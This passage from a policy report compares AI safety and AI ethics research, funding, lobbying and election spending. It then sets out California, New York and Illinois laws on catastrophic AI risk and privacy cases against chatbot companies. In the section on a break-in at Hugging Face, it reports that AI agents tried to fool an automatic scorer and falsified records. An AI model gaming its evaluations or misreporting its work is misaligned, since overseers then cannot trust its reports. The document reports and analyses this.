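Ethics papers, however, stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and their number rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. Safety and ethics together went from about 5% of papers to about 12%, so safety's added share came from the rest of machine learning. The one sign that safety may have displaced ethics comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where most technical researchers publish. Ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers there by 2025. Counts like these also can't show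 how many young researchers would have studied discrimination if safety had not become fashionable.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were directly about catastrophe, meaning that they dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three quarters dealt with how models work inside, attacks that make them misbehave, or training them to behave as intended. That count of 28 understates the effort, since many people study the inside of models because they fear a catastrophe, and companies and nonprofits publish much of their work on severe risks outside these conferences. Still, research on catastrophe seems unlikely to have crowded out other subjects at these conferences, because so few of the papers there are directly about it.

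Silva makes a stronger case about whom safety research leaves out. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups even in passing, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this result comes partly from the sorting rules, which put most papers on social bias under ethics. But of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm as a matter of safety, and that count does not depend on how the study sorted them.

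Some of those papers are about harm that safety measures cause. Developers use filters to keep hateful language out of a model's answers, and researchers have found that these filters can treat African American English as offensive. A chatbot may then refuse or misread a Black user's ordinary speech. This is a fault in a safety measure, but the researchers published their findings as ethics research.

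The evidence has weaknesses. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they missed any discussion of race later in a paper. One of the study's two authors checked 131 labels on which two language models disagreed, and agreed with the study's label in 73% of cases. For labels about race the figure was 86%, and all four mistakes about Black communities were papers wrongly left out. Roytburg and Miller, who mapped which researchers write together, had earlier sorted papers from many of the same conferences. Their ethics labels closely match the study's, but they counted more papers as safety because they included work on making ordinary models reliable and explainable.

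Silva attributes the neglect of race to the intellectual history of the AI safety movement, which some critics trace to eugenics. The counts don't establish that, because they would look much the same if most safety researchers were engineers who like problems they can score automatically, and 94% of the papers use automatic scoring. Race is neglected under either explanation. Some prominent people have also openly ranked present harms below catastrophic risk. While discussing surveillance and other present dangers, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, once said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

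Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Silva notes two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

### Money and legislators' time

Funding is harder to trace, but Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate in *AI in on the march* that civic groups working on AI's risks, from algorithmic bias to extinction, receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Because the two camps together receive so little, funding for either could grow a great deal without reducing the other's.

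Published foundation grants show no collapse in funding for work on present harms after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru. Its earlier grant to the institute was $1 million over three years. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

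A few grants from 2023 can show that funding for work on present harms did not fall suddenly, but they can't rule out a slow decline. Much of the money for research on catastrophe comes from Open Philanthropy and other donors with links to effective altruism. Gebru's institute loses nothing if those donors would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, but it does lose money if a foundation that used to fund civil rights work has changed its priorities.

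Legislators have limited time, and opinion studies don't measure how they spend it. Voters may care as much as ever about biased hiring software while the committee that could regulate it spends its hearings on bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open how warnings of catastrophe affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers. The committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

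The evidence from government action is mixed. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects close to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days earlier, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as severe risks. California passed its law on catastrophic risk and its law on companion chatbots in the same session. By contrast, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition from September 2026, complains that warnings of extinction had produced almost no response in Washington. President Trump had dismissed the concern, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not rush to regulate.

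Researchers could get better evidence by counting the hearings, amendments and staff assigned to present harms and to catastrophic risk before and after spring 2023, and by comparing legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with those that heard little.

### The case that warnings serve the industry

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have a new way of responding to evidence of harm. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic other industries later copied. AI companies, he says, don't dispute the evidence of present harm, but advertise their product as a threat to civilisation, which even the nuclear industry never did. They describe future harm so terrible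 that present harm looks minor, and present themselves as the only people able to handle it.

He relies mostly on timing. Until 2023, official documents in Washington and Brussels discussed AI risks such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused their own work. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction that AI company heads had signed in May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

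This is the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests. The speech is the best evidence for it, because it combines alarm about the distant future with trust in companies to regulate themselves. Care2 makes a similar complaint about September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. Care2 says the companies proposed oversight by evaluators they would choose themselves.

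The timing fits other explanations too. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and gave people who had worried about advanced AI for years a concrete example to cite. The pause letter came from a nonprofit, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. A company trying to escape present rules is unlikely to have wanted the letter's proposals on watermarks and liability. Kayser-Bril doubts there was any secret meeting and thinks executives more likely saw how well the story worked and went along with it. That is plausible, but the warnings could still be true even if they benefit the people who give them.

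Another version of the charge is that large companies want strict rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Google could easily pay $10 million a year for compliance, but that expense could bankrupt a start-up. This would be a good argument against requiring every developer to have a licence, but it is weaker against SB 53, whose computation threshold exempts most start-ups.

### What companies do when a bill arrives

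Most AI companies have fought binding rules on catastrophic risk, which we would not expect if they talked about catastrophe only to escape rules on present harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written that year by a member of the AI safety community, cites a Politico report that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules on advanced AI.

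The industry has also fought rules on present harms. Transformer's article describes a trade association's apparently successful campaign against Connecticut's AI bill, which dealt largely with discrimination by algorithms. Members of the European Parliament held two thirds of their 2023 meetings on AI with companies and trade associations. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly asking for regulation.

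Companies also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said people should focus on current problems with AI rather than "speculative future risks". But when Meta and YouTube were on trial over addictive design in 2026, their experts argued that the evidence of present harm from their products was too weak.

Transformer concludes that the two camps should stop fighting each other and unite against the industry's lobbyists. Its author has a stake in this, since the accusation of distraction is aimed at his own side. The lobbying record mainly undermines the claim that companies want catastrophic-risk laws instead of consumer laws. It is still consistent with the weaker charge that executives like to discuss catastrophe in speeches and voluntary pledges, where doing so has few consequences for them, but lose interest when a legislature writes it into a bill.

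### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

The industry does not act as one. In the 2026 US elections, AI companies and their investors paid for campaigns on both sides.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investor Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It says it wants a national framework for AI, a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. One of its strategists told Fox News that its candidates would help deliver "a stronger, more prosperous" country. People who think both kinds of AI risk are overstated can reasonably argue that dozens of different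 state laws would burden a useful technology for little benefit.

Public First, on the other side, backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic described the nonprofit as opposing "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", as quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026).

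By late June the safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and the groups that want lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to a count by Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). But the safety groups had much less in reserve. Leading the Future had $31 million ready for the autumn, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), while the Republican arm of the Public First network had about $315,000. Meta ran separate committees for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists one with $45 million and another, with $20 million, that had not yet spent anything.

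Both sides concentrated on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on severe risks from advanced AI. The day before the Democratic primary, the tracker showed that the safety network had spent $10.8 million supporting him and an arm of Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Supporters of the capture theory have to explain why AI investors would spend $8 million to defeat a legislator who wrote a law on catastrophic risk if such laws served their interests.

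Otherwise, the primaries show little about what the money achieved, because groups that back likely winners will have good records whether or not their advertisements work. An article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's website reports that 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, and that Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races, the Bores race. After the November general election, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well, though AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

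Anthropic warns of catastrophe more than most companies do, and it spends heavily to elect people who would regulate it. Its donations are consistent with sincere concern, but also with a wish to improve its reputation or to bring in rules that it expects to hurt its rivals more. Its position on a binding rule that would hurt it more than its competitors, such as a limit on a product in which it leads the market, would reveal more about its motives.

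### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, days after the company leaders called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

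Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price goes up and customers suffer, even if the bakers are sincerely worried about overeating. Under American law, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't prove that. They would also have to address the possibility that each company has its own reasons to go more slowly, such as fear of being sued over an escaped agent.

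The suit complicates the capture theory as AlgorithmWatch presents it. Kayser-Bril complains that executives called for a pause and carried on as before, while the subscribers complain that companies agreed to hold back a product that customers are paying for. Both could be right about different years, but a call for a slowdown can't be an empty gesture and the basis of an effective cartel at the same time.

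It also shows an obstacle for companies that want to reduce catastrophic risk together. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if it agrees with them to slow down together, it may face an antitrust suit. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may discuss. A legal duty to test models and hold back dangerous ones would avoid much of the problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

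## What do laws aimed at catastrophic risk require?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release an AI model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong, but don't forbid any company to release a dangerous model.

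### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations, and more than $100 million worth of computing power, to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

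"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a crime that a model committed with little human supervision. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties".

An independent auditor would have checked each developer every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could have asked a court for damages or an order to change a company's conduct. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing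 power could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat violation.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he wrote that it might give people a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, as The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports.

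The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, so someone worried about catastrophe could make it. The second is closer to the platform-harm framing. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, resolves neither objection. It has the same computation threshold, takes no account of the setting in which a model is used, and adds a revenue test that exempts more companies. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring much less, which may at least make it less likely to give people a false sense of security.

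### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

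New York's law was originally much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An amendment then replaced most of the text with that of California's SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

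All three laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

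AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires only large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, which can include models it has not yet released.

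The table shows where the laws differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
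| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

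California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for warning the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

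Law firms disagree about whether the three laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model for the states, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The definitions are nearly identical, so a company can use one framework everywhere, but it will need to meet the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid all of them.

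### Why legislators chose this approach

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators could instead have written technical standards, such as a list of tests that every model must pass. But researchers don't yet agree on which tests would show that a model is safe, and a list written in 2025 might already be out of date. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly argues against waiting for that evidence before legislating, because if AI's capabilities jumped suddenly, society could be unprepared or unable to reduce the risk.

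Lawmakers could also have regulated the uses of AI instead of the models. A health regulator, for example, could set rules for hospitals that use AI in diagnosis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of regulating uses say it leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say it puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology. Carnegie adds that rules on uses can be just as burdensome, and often more so. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage these risks alone.

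Howell is right that a developer can't foresee every use of its model. But rules for hospitals and banks would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no hospital or bank was using them.

### Nine frameworks compared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine frameworks and covers developments up to June 2026. Six are state bills, including SB 1047 and the three that became law. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic.

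All nine expect a developer to write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess its models' risks and reduce them. The duty to be able to shut a model down completely disappeared after SB 1047. Mandatory outside evaluation has had a less settled history. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. New York's dropped it too, along with whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. Illinois kept both. (CSIS lists Illinois among the states that allow 15 days to report most incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a limit of 72 hours.)

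CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed, while those resembling what companies already did became law. It thinks the frameworks are alike because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape most of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code. The agreement among the nine frameworks would be better evidence that these measures work if nine groups had reached it independently. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator and doubts that they are enough.

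The frameworks differ much more in which harms they aim to prevent. American bills set high thresholds of deaths or financial damage, while the EU's rules also cover harms such as violations of fundamental rights.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to serious harm of a certain size and kind. The event has to meet two conditions:

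1. A single incident kills or seriously injures *more than* 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. Falling share prices do not count as damage.
2. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

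The definition requires both the specified number of casualties and one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law presents these as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader than it is. An Assembly committee analysis confirms the "single incident" wording (California State Assembly). New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The table applies the definition to five invented events. Assume that the model is a frontier model and contributed materially to the harm.

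| Event | Large enough, in a single incident? | Listed conduct? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a group expert help in making a nerve agent, and one release seriously injures 51 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack seriously injures exactly 50 people | No | Yes | No |
| 500 users of one chatbot die by suicide in separate cases over a year | No | Probably not | No |
| An unsupervised agent attacks a hospital's computers, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes | Yes |
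| A criminal directs the agent through every step of the hospital attack | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The difference between 50 and 51 casualties matters less than it seems because the law is about risk, and no company can forecast an attack that precisely. A developer that expects a few dozen casualties from a nerve agent has to take seriously the possibility of a few hundred.

The suicides show how SB 53's definition settles the dispute between the two framings within that law. Separate deaths can't add up to a catastrophe, however many there are. A lawyer might argue that the deaths had one cause, such as an update that made the chatbot more flattering, and that the update was the incident. A court might consider this argument, since SB 53 doesn't define "incident" on its own. But the lawyer would still have to show that the chatbot's conduct was on the definition's list. Encouraging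 a suicide is a separate crime in California, and it isn't one of the four crimes the definition names.

The words "single incident" also exclude Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock. Legislators took a side in a disagreement among people who worry about catastrophe, as well as in the disagreement between those people and everyone else.

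The last row of the table is more surprising, because a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore seems to exclude harm caused by a person who directs the model throughout, however many people die, unless the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. SB 1047 would have covered a model that only gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. Misuse by human hackers is one of the more plausible ways for a frontier model to hurt many people, so this is a serious gap even for someone who accepts the catastrophic-risk framing.

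### The complaint that ordinary harms are left out

A company could comply fully with these laws even if its chatbot has been involved in hundreds of deaths. Another could face a penalty for publishing its risk assessment late, though its model has hurt nobody. People who think AI safety is mainly about users will find this perverse.

The usual reply is that other laws deal with other harms. California has SB 243 for companion chatbots, and the duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws, so a family can still sue. Lowering SB 53's threshold to one death would not help families much, because the duties that follow from the definition of catastrophic risk are mostly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. A plan to protect model weights from theft, for example, would not help a lonely teenager who uses a chatbot.

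This argument is a sound reason to have a separate law, but a weaker reason to call SB 53 *the* AI safety law, as officials sometimes do. It also holds only where the other laws exist. A legislature that passed only a copy of SB 53 would leave chatbot deaths unaddressed.

### Will the thresholds last?

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, and most state bills have copied it. The threshold is practical because a company can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins, and because it excludes the great majority of developers. But computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve.

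Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, then in two years another developer could match it with

4 × 10^26 / 2^2 = 10^26

operations. That is exactly at the threshold, and the law covers only models above it. From then on, a developer could build the same dangerous model without being a frontier developer at all. The line can also fail in the other direction, by covering models that were impressive in 2025 and are ordinary now. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of both errors.

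Outsiders also have trouble telling which developers exceed the threshold. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models over 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because Epoch's figures are estimates and its list leaves out Anthropic and Google, which make some of the most capable models.

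The revenue test creates another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would not count as "large", however powerful its model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty provisions in all three states apply only to large developers. If it failed to report an incident, it would not face the fine that Google would.

SB 53 makes some provision for these problems. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But only the legislature can change them. An early draft would have let the attorney general change them directly. That would have been faster, but it would have let one elected official decide which companies the law covers. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller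 model as risky. The same power in California would have addressed Newsom's objection to SB 1047 better than anything in SB 53 does.

### Holding companies to their own promises

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for the approach. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company promises to have an outside laboratory test whether each of its models can help with bioweapons, then skips the test once. It has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. If it had promised only to use outside laboratories when it considered them appropriate, it could probably have skipped every test without a violation.

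A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies' promises look weak, since Stelling and colleagues gave their frameworks low scores in 2025.

Supporters can answer that these laws at least make companies' promises public, even weak ones. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. A large developer that does no such tests must now still publish a summary of its risk assessments, so journalists, customers and rival companies can see how little it contains. Its published framework could also help a plaintiff show that the developer knew about a danger. This kind of pressure works on companies that care about their reputation, which are probably not the most dangerous ones.

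The state also needs to find out when a company breaks a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has a better solution, which requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

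The auditor will check whether the company has complied with the law, which largely requires it to have a framework and follow it. An audit could therefore find that a company complies even though its framework is inadequate. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and may recommend improvements after finding a serious failure to comply. Those findings may embarrass the company into doing more.

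The penalties are small for large developers. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, with $500 million a year. A company could easily lose more than that by delaying a major release for a week to finish its safety tests.

### Would SB 53 apply to the Hugging Face break-in?

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. When Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in, he relied on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 would have given him less basis for a suit, though the break-in looks like the kind of event the law was meant to address.

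SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, and no one was killed or injured. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage was far too small to qualify. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

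A lawyer could argue that the break-in fits this last type. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack software, not whether they would deceive anyone. METR found that the agents tried to fool the automatic scorer and falsified some records. But OpenAI could answer that a scorer is not a safety control, and that attempts to raise a test score do not show an increased risk of mass death. Reasonable people could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. SB 1047 had a looser definition, which included any incident in which a model acted on its own, beyond what a user had asked for, and so demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

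Even if Bonta could prove a violation, SB 53 would let him recover only a civil penalty, while the older laws may also allow the court-ordered changes he is seeking. A breach of OpenAI's own framework could be easier to prove than an unreported incident, since the framework is public, but it would bring the same modest penalty.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both will combine the cases and leave out names. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of the first choices will be how much detail to put in those reports. If they give only a total, readers won't be able to tell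 whether a low number means that few incidents occurred or that companies decided few incidents met the definition.

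## What do laws aimed at privacy and platform harms require?

Regulators used privacy law against ChatGPT in March 2023, two and a half years before California passed its first law on companion chatbots. Legislators have since borrowed most of their ideas for chatbot laws from earlier fights over social media. Privacy and chatbot laws protect individuals and apply to a company regardless of how much computation went into its model.

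### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had launched the chatbot less than four months earlier and had no establishment in the EU, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded with an emergency ban. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* starts on 30 March, ten days after the breach. The Garante could act this fast without a law about AI because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied to companies that handle the personal data of people in Europe.

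In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). According to *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Garante said that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages. It also said that OpenAI had not run a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

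Data protection law asks several questions that are awkward for a company that builds a language model.

A company needs a lawful basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which a shop can ask for before it stores a customer's address. A company that collects much of the public internet cannot ask everyone whose name appears there, so it usually has to argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the interests of those people.

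The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, but a language model can produce a fluent, false account of a real person's criminal record even if its training text contained no errors. This is because it writes by predicting one fragment of text after another.

People can ask an organisation to erase what it holds about them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), a model encodes patterns from its training data but does not store the data directly, so deleting a page from the dataset does not remove its influence on the finished model. Retraining the model without that page would remove it completely, but the committee cites an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost $63 million. Blocking the model from mentioning someone is cheaper, but it hides the information without removing it.

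*Are any of the users children?* A company that doesn't know its users' ages can't give children the extra protection that the law requires.

Italy's case left these questions unresolved. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, because the Garante had no authority to impose it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the complaints.

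So a privacy regulator could stop a new AI product within days, but three years later there was still no final ruling on whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record in its subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors".

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, explain why privacy is both easier and harder to address than other AI risks. American states have spent years building data privacy laws that they can adapt to AI. California, for example, has clarified that its privacy act covers personal information in an AI system's output. But privacy is also harder to protect because many of AI's benefits depend on processing large amounts of sensitive data. For instance, a chatbot that remembers a user's illness gives her better advice, but the record it keeps could hurt her.

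### Character.AI's chat histories

In October 2026 Character.AI, the company that settled with Megan Garcia over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a plan to auction users' private chats with the company's characters on 1 December, along with IP addresses and other data. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to people registered as minors. A bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because it included no safeguards for the people whose chats would be sold.

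People confide in a companion chatbot because it seems like a friend, so the records of their conversations are sensitive. Anyone who bought these records could learn which teenagers had considered suicide. A law that covered only what chatbots may say to children would not address this danger.

### California's first companion chatbot law

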